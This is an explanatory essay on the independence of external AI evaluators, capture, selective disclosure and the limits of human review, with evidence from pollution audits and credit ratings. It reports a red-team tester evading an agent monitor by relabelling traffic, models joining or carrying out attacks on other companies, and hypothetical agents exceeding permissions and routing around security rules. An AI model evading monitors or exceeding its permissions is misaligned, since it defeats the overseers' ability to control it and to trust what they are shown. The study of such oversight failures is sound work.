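# Who evaluates the evaluators: the independence of AI evaluators and the limits of human review of machine-written summaries

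## What external evaluation of AI is and how it can fail

In an external evaluation of an artificial intelligence (AI) system, an organisation outside the developer tests the system or reviews the developer's safety claims. The practice has developed around "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose systems from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Customers, insurers, legislators and the public want to know how safe these systems are, but almost none of them can examine the evidence, because the developer holds it. An external evaluator sees more of that evidence than the public can and reports what it finds.

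*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "verification" for confirming a specific claim, such as how much computing power went into training a model, and "evaluation" for measuring the properties of a model or a company. It reserves "audit" for rigorous work of both kinds that relies on deep access to confidential material, and concludes that frontier AI auditing in that full sense did not yet exist at the end of 2025. In everyday use, "evaluation" covers all three.

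### The stages of an evaluation

In its Risk Report of February 2026, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development (R&D). METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which tests frontier models and reviews developers' risk assessments, provided an outside check of that argument in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). METR also published the dates of most of the steps in its review.

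The developer and the evaluator first agree on a scope, and the evaluator will not find faults outside it, however good the work is. METR, for example, reviewed one section of the Risk Report, and its conclusion covers only Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models. It did not review the two sections on chemical and biological weapons.

Evaluators also differ in how much access they get. On March 6 Anthropic gave a small METR team a confidential supplement, which included an internal review of the report and the questions from a staff survey, and the team could discuss it with Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel. An evaluator needs other kinds of access to test the model itself. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) asks for a version of the model that does not refuse harmful requests, a way to switch safeguards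 off, the ability to train the model further, and regular talks with the engineers who know it best. According to Brundage and colleagues, most evaluators have only the access ordinary users have, which lets them send the model a prompt and read the answer.

Then the evaluator tests the system or reads the records, often under time pressure. UK AISI aims for three tiers of testing. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. Manual testing takes one to two weeks, and full probing by experts takes several weeks. Worrying results in one tier trigger the next. Staff also write and approve the experimental plan and a draft of the report before they receive the model, so they have fewer decisions to make in a hurry.

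METR's work on the Risk Report was mostly reading and argument. It sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on March 25 and a draft of its review on April 14. On April 27 it sent two versions of the review, one assessing the Risk Report as it stood and one assessing it as Anthropic planned to amend it. METR dropped one significant objection and one minor one from the second version. A developer who fixes a fault can fairly expect the reviewer to drop the objection. But a reader who saw only the second version would not learn of the original fault, so METR described the differences in an appendix.

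Once the evaluator has drafted its report, the developer checks it for confidential information. Under a nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic could redact sensitive passages and METR could say publicly that it had, but Anthropic redacted nothing. Anthropic also held a general veto over publication, which METR attributes to the process being at a pilot stage and hopes to eliminate.

Publication terms vary widely between engagements. The contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) require assessors to submit research publications for written approval. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a less restrictive arrangement, an exit clause that lets the developer block the findings but still makes the engagement's purpose and dates public. It also describes the freer terms of METR's Frontier Risk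 Report, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared confidential information and let METR publish without their approval, although some supporting context was omitted without each omission being marked.

The published account of an external evaluation can be anything from a notice that a review took place to a long report with methods and evidence. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* has a reasonable list of what to disclose: the system, the tools it could use, the methods for drawing out its abilities, the resources available, and the checks on the results. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US government agency NTIA, argues that this disclosure matters most in a young field, because where evaluators share no standard benchmarks, readers need to know the scope and method to understand or compare findings at all.

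The developer influences most of these stages. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that frontier companies largely control what gets assessed, who tests, who pays, what becomes public and how people interpret the results. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to admit embedded evaluators with access close to an employee's, but even these evaluators would need the company's invitation.

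### Staff, contractors and independents

*Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Harvey and colleagues, 2022) sorts evaluations by the evaluator's relationship to the company. The company's own staff carry out first-party evaluations, contractors carry out second-party evaluations, and evaluators with no contractual relationship with the company carry out third-party evaluations. Second-party and third-party evaluations, or more plainly "contracted" and "independent" evaluations, are both external.

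Anthropic's survey of its own staff about Opus 4.6 is a first-party evaluation. The company asked 16 employees whether the model could stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest extra tooling.

OpenAI contracts the assessors in its external testing programme. They sign nondisclosure agreements, and OpenAI offers all of them compensation in money or free use of its models, though some decline it. OpenAI says that payment never depends on the result.

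*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) is an independent evaluation that scores developers' published safety policies clause by clause. Anthropic's policy earned 50% on third-party replication because Anthropic promised to release key materials but did not require anyone outside the company to repeat its tests. This kind of evaluation requires no permission, but it covers only what the developer chose to publish, and a company with a good policy can still ignore it.

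More independent evaluators tend to have less access to relevant material. In 2024, NTIA judged that internal evaluations were more mature and benefited from better access, but that companies may go easier on themselves than an outsider would.

Many arrangements fall between the categories. Anthropic did not hire METR, but METR reviewed the Risk Report under a nondisclosure agreement. METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, though it does accept access and tokens (in effect, free use of the models) from the companies it assesses. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points to earlier research on audits called "external" even though the developer chose and paid the assessor, set the scope and could sometimes veto unfavorable findings. Companies can also use the label as advertising. Costanza-Chock and colleagues recount how pymetrics, a company that sells software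 for screening job candidates, marketed a "third-party audit" that it had paid for and that several of its employees had co-written. Members of the research community objected in an open letter. Asking who paid, who set the scope and who could stop publication is safer than relying on the label.

### Incompetence, capture and error

An evaluator might publish a clean report on a system that has a serious fault. One explanation is incompetence, meaning that the evaluator lacked the skill or the access to find the fault. The term is harsh, since it covers even a brilliant team that had too little access.

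Charnock and colleagues describe a fault that few outsiders could have found. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves). The system monitored only traffic that the software labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. By changing a single setting, the tester could relabel an agent's traffic and route it around the monitor. Someone with only a customer's access could not have seen this. Evaluators can also lack expertise. METR did not look deeply into Anthropic's claim that automation of AI research would give early warning of automation in other dangerous fields, because, it said, it lacked expertise in areas such as biological weapons and cybersecurity.

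Evaluation can also fail through capture, in which an evaluator comes to serve the interests or outlook of the company it evaluates because of money, access, careers or shared views. A captured evaluator has reasons not to find faults or not to report them. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators may soften their findings if they depend on the developer for future work or grow close to its staff. This can happen without anyone lying, as when an evaluator picks the gentler of two tests or accepts an explanation it should have questioned further. A developer's veto over a report is not itself capture, since the evaluator may have been honest, but an evaluator who expects a veto may start to write reports the developer will approve.

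Finally, a competent and honest evaluator can still be mistaken. According to UK AISI, testers may underestimate a model because users later find better prompts or tools than the testers tried, or overestimate it if they tune their methods on the same tasks that they then score. Developers' own evaluators face the same difficulty. Charnock and colleagues cite an Anthropic model nicknamed "Hacker-Opus", in which the company's automated tests detected no severe misalignment, although the model showed a strong tendency to join in a simulated attack on another company.

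The line between incompetence and error is blurry, and "Hacker-Opus" may be a borderline case. One workable test is to call a failure incompetence if a better qualified or better informed evaluator would have caught the fault using the methods available at the time.

The three failures need different remedies, and a remedy for one can make another more likely. More access helps against incompetence, but evaluators who spend months in a developer's offices may grow close to its staff, which increases the risk of capture. Paying evaluators from a common fund reduces one cause of capture but does not prevent honest mistakes. Outsiders may be unable to tell the failures apart, because all three can lead to a report that lists no problems.

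### From the raw record to a judgement

Every finding starts from a raw record: the complete transcripts, logs and test results. People or machines select part of this record and summarise it. A human reviewer then decides what the evidence means, based on that summary.

AI models now do much of the intermediate work in evaluations. UK AISI uses language models to grade answers, after calibrating them against human experts' scores. The evaluators who investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in 2026 had too much material to manage without AI help. Brundage and colleagues suggest using AI-written summaries to let auditors learn from material too sensitive to share directly. Auditors could not check these summaries against the original material, because the purpose is to keep that material hidden from them.

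The choice of excerpts and the summary need separate checks. For example, suppose a company has a thousand transcripts of an AI agent at work, and in forty of them the agent tries to get around a security rule. A reviewer will see ten excerpts and a short summary.

In one version, a search program picks ten transcripts in which the task finished without an error message. None of the forty transcripts in which the agent exceeded its permissions is among them. The summary reads, "In all ten cases the agent stayed within its permissions." This is true, but it leaves the reviewer with a false belief about the agent.

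In another version, the selection is good, with five ordinary transcripts, five of the forty, and a note that such cases make up 4% of the total. But the summary reads, "The agent completed its tasks, and sometimes tried other routes when one was closed." Every word of that is defensible, but the reader will not guess that a security rule had closed the route.

A careful reviewer can catch the slanted summary by reading the ten excerpts, but can't detect the poor selection without seeing what was left out of the other 990 transcripts. That requires access to the full record, or at least the right to draw a sample from it. Even a random sample can miss the problem if it is too small. If the reviewer draws ten of the thousand transcripts at random, there is about a 66% chance of getting none of the forty. Reducing that chance to 5% takes a sample of about seventy.

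Anthropic's report of its staff survey came close to the slanted summary, though there was no sign of bad intent. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. Five had at first given answers that suggested otherwise, and Anthropic followed up with them in direct messages. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR wrote that an accurate summary would have been that one participant did not answer directly and the other 15, after the follow-up, put the chance below 50%. That was the lowest option on the form, so someone who thought the chance was 40% would have ticked the same box as someone who thought it was zero. METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations. It expected Anthropic to correct the wording.

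METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but mainly because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. METR's agreement with the conclusion therefore doesn't show that the evidence Anthropic offered for it was sound.

### Who evaluates the evaluators

If evaluators can fail in all these ways, somebody should evaluate them. The same reasoning applies to that somebody, and so on without end.

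In the title of a 2022 paper, when the field barely existed, Costanza-Chock and colleagues asked who audits the auditors. They listed 438 people and 189 organisations involved in auditing algorithms, surveyed 152 people and interviewed ten. One interviewee, Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute, told them that AI auditing "isn't really a thing at this point". Only 56 of the 152 people surveyed had ever taken part in an audit, and 90 were in the United States, so the survey is weak evidence about auditors in general. The audits concerned systems such as hiring software and facial recognition, but two of the paper's six recommendations apply directly to frontier models: a formal system for evaluating auditors, possibly with accreditation, and a legal requirement to disclose key audit findings for peer review.

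Later proposals mostly add a layer of oversight above the evaluators. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, as part of a system modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of listed companies in the United States. Kalkar and colleagues want a body that decides which organisations qualify as evaluators and keeps checking that they still qualify. Either might be a good idea, but the new body would also need oversight.

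A chain of evaluators is pointless when each check is of the same kind as the one below it. Suppose two evaluators each miss 10% of serious faults. If their misses are unrelated, only 1% of the faults will get past both. If they run the same tests and have the same blind spot, they will both miss the same 10%, and a third evaluator running those tests will add nothing. This is correlated error, and the remedy is a different kind of check. METR's use of the months of public deployment was such a check, because a flaw in the staff survey could not have affected it. However, this check comes only after release and depends on someone noticing and reporting trouble.

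Public records also allow people with no authority over an evaluator to check its work. Costanza-Chock and colleagues describe how ProPublica journalists analysed a commercial system that scored defendants on their risk of reoffending, and showed that it falsely flagged Black defendants more often than white ones. This kind of checking is harder for frontier AI because much of the record is confidential, partly for good reasons.

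Penalties for error can also reduce the need for another layer of oversight. An evaluator that could lose its accreditation, or have to pay damages for false assurance as financial auditors sometimes do, has a reason to look for its own mistakes before others do. But liability can also narrow what evaluators are willing to assess. One commenter told NTIA that if AI auditors could be held liable, their audits should stay as close as possible to yes-or-no questions. Many of the questions people most want answered about AI systems can't be put that way.

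## What theory says about paid evaluators and selected evidence

Economists developed theories of capture by studying government regulators. An AI evaluator has much less power than a regulator, since it usually can't keep a product off the market. But both know more than the people who rely on their findings, and both examine companies that care a great deal about those findings.

### Theories of capture

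In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". A common view at the time was that governments regulate industries to protect the public. An industry could ask the state for a subsidy, but Stigler thought it would often prefer protection from new competitors, because they would claim a share of any subsidy. The Civil Aeronautics Board, for example, had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938. Regulation can also hold back a rival product. Texas and Louisiana let trucks carry 14,000 pounds if they served only one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if they served two or more and so competed with the railways. Voters rarely stop such rules, because they can't vote on each one separately and each rule costs each voter very little.

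Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article. His famous sentence claims too much, and a fifty-year retrospective in ProMarket puts that overstatement first among the article's weaknesses. The economist Sam Peltzman defends a less absolute version of the claim, which Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises. Rules that improve health or safety on balance can still protect large firms, because they can afford to comply and small firms often can't. Many smaller American banks closed or were sold because of the costs of the Dodd-Frank reforms, which were meant to make banks safer. An expensive licence for AI evaluators could likewise protect the evaluators already in business.

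Stigler's theory concerns the rules. In *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, Laffont and Tirole (1991) modelled a supervisor who reports on a firm, a position closer to that of an AI evaluator. In the version they circulated in 1988, Congress regulates a monopoly but can't see how efficient it is, so Congress relies on an agency that sometimes finds hard evidence of the firm's true costs and sometimes finds nothing. The agency can't forge evidence, but it can hide what it found and claim that the search failed. An efficient firm gains when the agency hides evidence, because an uninformed Congress will pay it more than it needs.

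The firm can share that gain with the agency. Cash bribes are rare, but the firm can hold out the prospect of jobs, build personal friendships, or refrain from criticising the agency in public. These favours are an inefficient way to pay someone, so a favour worth $1 to the agency costs the firm more than $1, which Laffont and Tirole write as $(1 + λ). Collusion doesn't pay if

(1 + λ) × (R − N) ≥ B,

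where R is the agency's income when it reports the evidence, N is its income when it reports nothing, and B is what the firm gains from concealment. Suppose concealment is worth 10 million to the firm, and a favour worth 1 million to the agency costs the firm 2 million. The agency must then earn at least 5 million more for reporting the evidence than for reporting nothing.

To prevent collusion, Congress can reward the agency for evidence, make favours harder to deliver, or reduce what the firm gains from concealment. In the model, Congress pays the agency more for evidence and gives the firm a weaker reward for cutting costs. The weaker reward shrinks the gain from concealment but makes the firm less efficient. An efficient firm also earns less profit than it would if collusion were impossible. The possibility of collusion is therefore costly even though nobody pays a bribe in equilibrium.

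The model takes the agency's chance of finding evidence as given, so it leaves out an evaluator that avoids having to hide evidence by choosing a test that is unlikely to find problems. This gap is important for anyone applying the model to AI.

It also assumes that the supervisor sees itself as separate from the industry it supervises. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, Kwak (2014) described how regulators might come to favour an industry without getting anything from it. He argued that they are more likely to adopt a position if it comes from people they see as part of their own group, people of higher status, or people in their social circle. In 2010, staff preparing the new American consumer finance agency visited a large financial institution. An executive introduced himself to an employee of the institution's existing regulator, thinking the employee was one of the visitors,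 and was told, "No, I'm one of you."

Kwak's experimental evidence comes from settings other than regulation. Swiss military officers in training trusted members of their own randomly assigned platoons more than members of other platoons. In another experiment, people labelled "stars" after a trivia quiz received better offers in a bargaining game, although the labels were effectively random. These results make cultural capture among regulators plausible but don't show how often it happens. Kwak (2016) concedes this in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, noting that regulatory decisions have many causes and that nobody collects good data on the social lives of regulators and lobbyists.

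AI evaluators are probably exposed to this kind of capture. Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023) noted in *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* that people with the skills to test frontier models often know each other. But group identity can also protect an evaluator. Kwak contrasts financial regulators with the US Environmental Protection Agency, whose staff often arrive with strong views about protecting the environment. Evaluators who took the job because they fear AI may likewise resist a developer's outlook, though they may also be too quick to see danger. Kalkar and colleagues warn of both industry capture and ideological capture.

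Don Moore and colleagues argued in 2006 that financial auditors can become biased in a similar way, through what they called moral seduction. Conflicts of interest gradually slant auditors' judgement, often without their noticing. When deciding whether a doubtful debt is worth anything, auditors who would like the client to be right may ask for less proof than those who don't care, and still think they are being fair. If Moore and colleagues are right, penalties for fraud will do little about this bias, because the auditors don't believe there is any fraud to hide. Removing the conflict of interest should work better.

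### What an adverse report costs the evaluator

An invented example shows how payment can discourage an evaluator from reporting a fault. A developer pays an evaluator 2 million a year, and renews the contract with 90% probability after a clean report and 50% after an adverse one. If the evaluator finds a serious fault, reporting it costs the evaluator 40% of 2 million, or 0.8 million, in expected fees.

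Staying silent can also cost the evaluator money. If the fault later causes trouble and someone traces it back to the evaluation, the evaluator will face 10 million in damages and lost business. If the chance of this is 5%, silence has an expected cost of 0.5 million and is cheaper than reporting. If the chance is 10%, the expected cost is 1 million and reporting is cheaper. The two options break even at 8%.

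The break-even point depends heavily on the assumptions. If losing the client means losing three years of fees, the expected loss is 2.4 million, and staying silent is more profitable until the chance of being traced reaches 24%. But fees aren't profit. If the evaluator's staff could earn 1.5 million a year working for someone else, an adverse report costs only 0.2 million, and a 2% chance of being traced is enough to make reporting worthwhile.

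The calculation leaves out other clients, who might avoid a strict evaluator or value its reputation. It also leaves out conscience and the unnoticed bias that Moore and colleagues describe, which involves no calculation. It includes the fault's harm to the public only to the extent that the evaluator might have to pay for it. Charging no fee doesn't remove the problem either. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but it needs continued access from developers, who can refuse it after an unwelcome report.

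Competition between evaluators could make the incentive stronger. Gruetzemacher and colleagues imagine a law that requires developers to get an accredited evaluation before release but lets them choose the evaluator. Every accredited evaluator would sell the same permission to release, so the least demanding ones would win the most customers. They also expect the problem to get worse over time, because evaluators that find few risks see less need to invest in better methods and then find even fewer. People also get used to clean reports, which makes an adverse one more awkward to deliver. This argument is based on incentives, with no data on evaluators, but an experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, tested what happens when the client no longer chooses or pays the auditor.

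### When missing evidence is bad news

Even an evaluator with no conflict of interest depends on the evidence it receives, and the developer often chooses that evidence. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom worked out conditions under which selective disclosure fails because readers infer that the withheld evidence is unfavorable.

Suppose a safety test gives every model a whole-number score from 1 to 10, each equally likely. Developers can publish the score or keep quiet, but they can't publish a false one. If everyone kept quiet, readers would assume the average, 5.5. Developers with scores of 6 or more would then publish to show that they are better than that. Readers would work out that the silent developers have scores from 1 to 5, with an average of 3, so developers with 4 or 5 would publish too. By the same reasoning, developers with 3 would publish next, and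 then those with 2. Only developers with a score of 1 have no reason to publish, so readers can take silence to mean a score of 1.

This requires that readers know the score exists, can check that a published score is true, and draw the right conclusion when a developer doesn't publish one. Publishing must also have little downside for the developer, who might withhold even a good score if publishing it would reveal a trade secret.

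The argument fails if readers can't tell whether the evidence exists. Suppose that half of all developers never ran the test and can't prove that they didn't. The silent developers now include some with nothing to publish, whose models average 5.5, and others hiding a bad score. When readers work through the same reasoning, they value a silent developer's model at about 4.6. A developer with a score of 5 still publishes, but those with scores from 1 to 4 stay silent, so readers value even a model that scored 1 at about 4.6.

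Laffont and Tirole's agency can likewise hide evidence, because it sometimes really does find nothing, so a false claim that it found nothing is believable. A public list of every test a developer has run, even without the results, would make this kind of hiding much harder. Readers could then ask for any missing result and treat a refusal as bad news.

Excerpts chosen by the developer deserve the same suspicion, because ten clean transcripts prove only that the record contains at least ten clean ones.

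### Random samples and chosen samples

Bayes' rule, the right way to update a probability on new evidence, shows how much weaker evidence can become when there is doubt about how it was selected. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 50% chance that an AI agent has a bad pattern of behaviour. The pattern shows in 3% of transcripts if it exists, and otherwise every transcript is clean. The reviewer reads a hundred transcripts drawn at random from a very large record, and all of them are clean.

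If the pattern existed, the chance of drawing a hundred clean transcripts would be 0.97^100, or about 4.8%. If it didn't exist, the chance would be 100%. The two possibilities started out equally likely, so the hundred clean transcripts lower the probability that the pattern exists from 50% to 0.048 / (0.048 + 1), or about 4.5%.

Now suppose someone else picked the hundred transcripts, and there is a 20% chance that the selection removed every bad one, as a poor search program might. If the pattern exists, the probability that the reviewer sees a hundred clean transcripts is the 20% chance that the selection removed the bad ones plus the 80% × 4.8% chance that a fair selection happened to include none, or about 24% in total. The probability that the pattern exists therefore falls only to 0.24 / (0.24 + 1), or about 19%.

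More transcripts from the same selector hardly help. Even if the reviewer read ten thousand of them and found nothing, the probability would never fall below 0.2 / 1.2, or about 17%, because a selector that removes every bad transcript can supply clean ones for as long as anyone wants to read them. A small sample from another source does much better:

| What the reviewer has read, all of it clean | Probability that the bad pattern exists |
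|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% |
| 100 random transcripts | about 4.5% |
| 100 chosen transcripts, with a 20% chance of a bad selector | about 19% |
| Any number of chosen transcripts from that selector | never below about 17% |
| 100 chosen transcripts, then 100 random ones | about 1% |

The 20% is an assumption, and a reviewer may have no good way to estimate it without testing the selector, either by drawing random samples or by checking how many known bad items it finds. A reviewer who doesn't know how the selection works should probably use a higher figure. At 50%, a hundred chosen transcripts would lower the probability only to about 34%.

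### What a second evaluator adds

A second evaluator helps less when its errors correlate with the first one's, and a simple formula gives the size of the effect. If each misses a share *m* of all faults, and their misses have a correlation of ρ, the share that gets past both is

*m*² + ρ*m*(1 − *m*).

Suppose two evaluators each miss 20 out of every 100 serious faults. If their misses are independent, the correlation is zero and 4 faults get past both. At a correlation of 0.5, 12 get past both. At a correlation of 1, the evaluators miss the same faults, so all 20 get past.

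A weaker evaluator can therefore be the better choice if it works differently from the first. A second evaluator that misses 40 faults out of 100, independently of the first, leaves 8 that neither detects. One that misses 20, but whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the first's, leaves 12. The best second evaluator may be one that searches where the first did not, since two evaluators that never miss the same fault would together catch every fault.

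Evaluators can come to share blind spots if they run the same public tests, train in the same small field, rely on the same AI model to read transcripts, or receive the same machine-written summary. Two evaluators paid by the same developer may also keep quiet about the same fault for the same reason. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recommend a more varied set of evaluators for reasons like these, but add that variety without coordination lets companies shop around for the most lax standards.

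Opposing pressures can also add up instead of balancing out. In Laffont and Tirole's model, a regulated firm and an environmental group can both gain from keeping Congress uninformed. The firm earns more, and the group gets less pollution because production falls. Their combined influence makes the regulation worse.

Readers seldom know how correlated two evaluators' errors are. Someone could measure this by planting known faults in a system and counting how many both evaluators miss. If two evaluators agree about a system without faults, that reveals very little about the correlation.

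### When there is too much to review

These methods all assume that somebody has time to read the evidence. Hiroki Naito argued in *The Supervision Paradox* (2026), a preprint, that human oversight becomes nominal once AI systems produce output faster than people can examine it. Reviewers keep approving the output and the institution appears to work from outside, but an approval no longer means that anyone has checked the output.

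*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) states the argument mathematically. Let *V* be the number of items that need review in a period, *L* the reviewer time each one needs, and *C* the total reviewer time available. Proper review is possible only if *V* × *L* ≤ *C*. If the load, *V* × *L*, grows by a fixed percentage each year while capacity grows by a fixed amount, the load will eventually exceed capacity, however large capacity starts.

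For example, suppose an institution starts with twice the capacity it needs. If its load grows by 30% a year and it adds reviewers equal to a tenth of its original capacity each year, it runs out of capacity in just under four years. If it hires only at the start, doubling its capacity adds just 2.6 years at that growth rate, and even a permanent 95% cut in the load adds just 11.4. Slowing the growth works better, since halving a moderate growth rate roughly doubles the time left.

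Naito limits the argument to fields that meet four conditions: errors can cause severe or irreversible harm; no mechanical check can establish whether an item is correct; a human reviewer or the organisation using the AI is answerable for errors; and anyone may submit material, regardless of how much reviewers can handle. The main examples are patent offices, courts and academic peer review. The argument would not cover a hospital whose fixed staff use AI for diagnosis, because the hospital controls its caseload.

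Some evidence suggests that review gets worse when reviewers have less time. Naito cites research on American patent examiners, who get fewer hours per application when they are promoted. They then search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid. But Naito calls the capacity formula an uncalibrated hypothesis, and nobody has measured how quickly the time needed per item is growing.

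More accurate AI does not solve the problem unless accuracy improves faster than volume grows. If AI triples the number of applications to a review agency and better screening halves its error rate, harmful approvals still rise by half. Better AI also makes it harder to keep reviewers alert, because they rarely find anything wrong. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes organisations that either overpay for supervision or lose it without noticing.

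Naito wrote about institutions that have to decide on every item, but AI evaluators often don't have to. They can sample instead, and a hundred random transcripts show common patterns in a record of a million about as well as in a record of ten thousand.

Human evaluators can't read enough randomly chosen transcripts to find rare events reliably. To have a 95% chance of catching something that happens once in 100,000 transcripts, an evaluator would have to read about 300,000 of them, which would take 25,000 hours at five minutes each. Missing even one case matters if the rare event is an agent attacking another company.

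Evaluators need machines to search for such events. Naito objects that a machine checker must itself be checked, and that this leads back to a human reviewer with limited time. The objection seems to overstate the problem of limited time, because people can estimate how often a checker fails from a fixed number of planted cases, however long the record grows. But this estimate only covers the kinds of misconduct that somebody thought to plant.

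## Evidence from other industries on who chooses and pays the auditor

Some of the best evidence on whether auditors favour the clients who hire them comes from factories in Gujarat, in western India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the results of two years of work with the state's pollution regulator.

### The Gujarat experiment

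From 1996, plants in Gujarat with a high potential to pollute had to send the regulator an environmental audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure the pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and report the readings.

Everyone involved thought the audits were unreliable, and the regulator reviewed them mostly as a formality, despite several safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off any that filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but doing the work properly at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

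The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. The researchers left 240 under the old system as a control group and randomly chose the other 233 for a new one, which had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
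- Staff from engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings. Auditors knew about the 20% chance, but the visits were unannounced and typically came about ten days after the audit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-measurements. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

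Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at some of the control plants, which were still audited under the old system, without telling the auditors that they might. For particulates (dust and soot) from boiler chimneys, auditors reported 7% of the control plants over the legal limit, while the colleges found 59% over it. Auditors reported 73% of particulate readings as between 75% and 100% of the limit, but the colleges found only 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

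The new system cut these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Of the 34 audit firms working in the second year, 15 had plants in both groups, and these firms reported more truthfully at the plants under the new system, so the drop didn't come from attracting more honest auditors. Some false reporting probably remained, since auditors under the new system still put 39% of particulate readings just below the limit, compared with 14% for the colleges.

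About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured the plants' emissions. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely readings vary) lower at plants under the new system than at control plants. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The estimate depends heavily on a few extremely high readings at control plants, and capping the top 1% of readings shrinks it to 0.11.

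Nearly all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. This is probably because plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest audit. The regulator ordered or threatened closure, or cut off utilities, in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit tenfold, but in less than 10% of cases where it exceeded the limit by less than 50%.

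### Four changes at once

Every plant in the treatment group got all four parts of the package, so comparing the two groups measures only the parts' combined effect. One part may have produced most of that effect while another contributed nothing. Testing every combination of the four parts would have taken 16 groups of about 30 plants each, and Duflo and colleagues thought their sample was too small even to test the parts one at a time.

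They also expected the parts to depend on each other. If plants could still choose their auditors, a flat fee from a central pool would not stop them from choosing lenient ones. Re-measurement would also be weak in that case, because a reputation for leniency would still win customers. And auditors who got higher pay without any checks could keep the extra money without improving their audits.

The timing suggests that accuracy pay may have had an effect. Reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the treatment plants, but not at the control plants, at the start of the second year, when accuracy pay began. However, the researchers did not randomise the introduction of accuracy pay, so anything else that affected only the treatment plants at that moment could have caused the jump. Re-measurement may also have helped. After colleges began visiting the control plants, auditors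 who had just had a reading checked reported more accurately at other control plants.

The pooled fund was one of four parts of the Gujarat experiment, so the results don't show how well a pool would work without random assignment and re-measurement. This limits how far the experiment supports a pooled fund for AI evaluators.

### Ratings paid for by the borrower

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Investors used to pay for these ratings, but in the early 1970s the agencies began to charge the issuers, the companies whose bonds they rate. Moody's switched in 1970 and Standard and Poor's (S&P) in 1974, so for four years the two agencies rated the same bonds while issuers paid Moody's and investors paid S&P.

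*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Before S&P followed Moody's in charging issuers, Moody's gave the same bond a higher rating than S&P did. Afterwards the difference disappeared, because S&P's ratings had risen by about a fifth of a rating category on average. They rose only for bonds where S&P had more reason to please the issuer, such as those likely to bring in higher fees.

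Nobody assigned the payers at random. Using Moody's as a benchmark rules out causes that affected both agencies, such as a change in the economy, but not something else that changed only at S&P. The comparison also can't show that the new ratings were wrong. An issuer that hires an agency may tell it things that outsiders don't know, and S&P may have rated some bonds too low before 1974 because it lacked that information.

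*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) argues for this second explanation. Compared with ratings paid for by investors, issuer-paid ratings became more accurate and timely predictors of default after the switch, and the more optimistic of these ratings predicted higher profits. Better information doesn't obviously explain why ratings rose only for the bonds with the larger conflicts of interest, so being hired by the company may make a rater both better informed and more generous. AI evaluators face the same trade-off when they depend on a developer for access.

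More recent evidence makes generous credit ratings harder to explain away. *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?* (Herpfer and Maturana, 2025) studies loans whose interest rate depends on the borrower's credit rating. The contracts often set rates in steps, so only some downgrades cost the borrower money. Under a 2005 loan to Disney, for example, a downgrade from A+ to A cost Disney nothing extra, but a further downgrade to A- could cost it up to about $225,000 a year.

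If agencies judged only default risk, this cost shouldn't affect their decisions. Herpfer and Maturana found that when the cost was one standard deviation higher, a downgrade was about 26% less likely in any given quarter. The effect was stronger for the agencies' more profitable clients.

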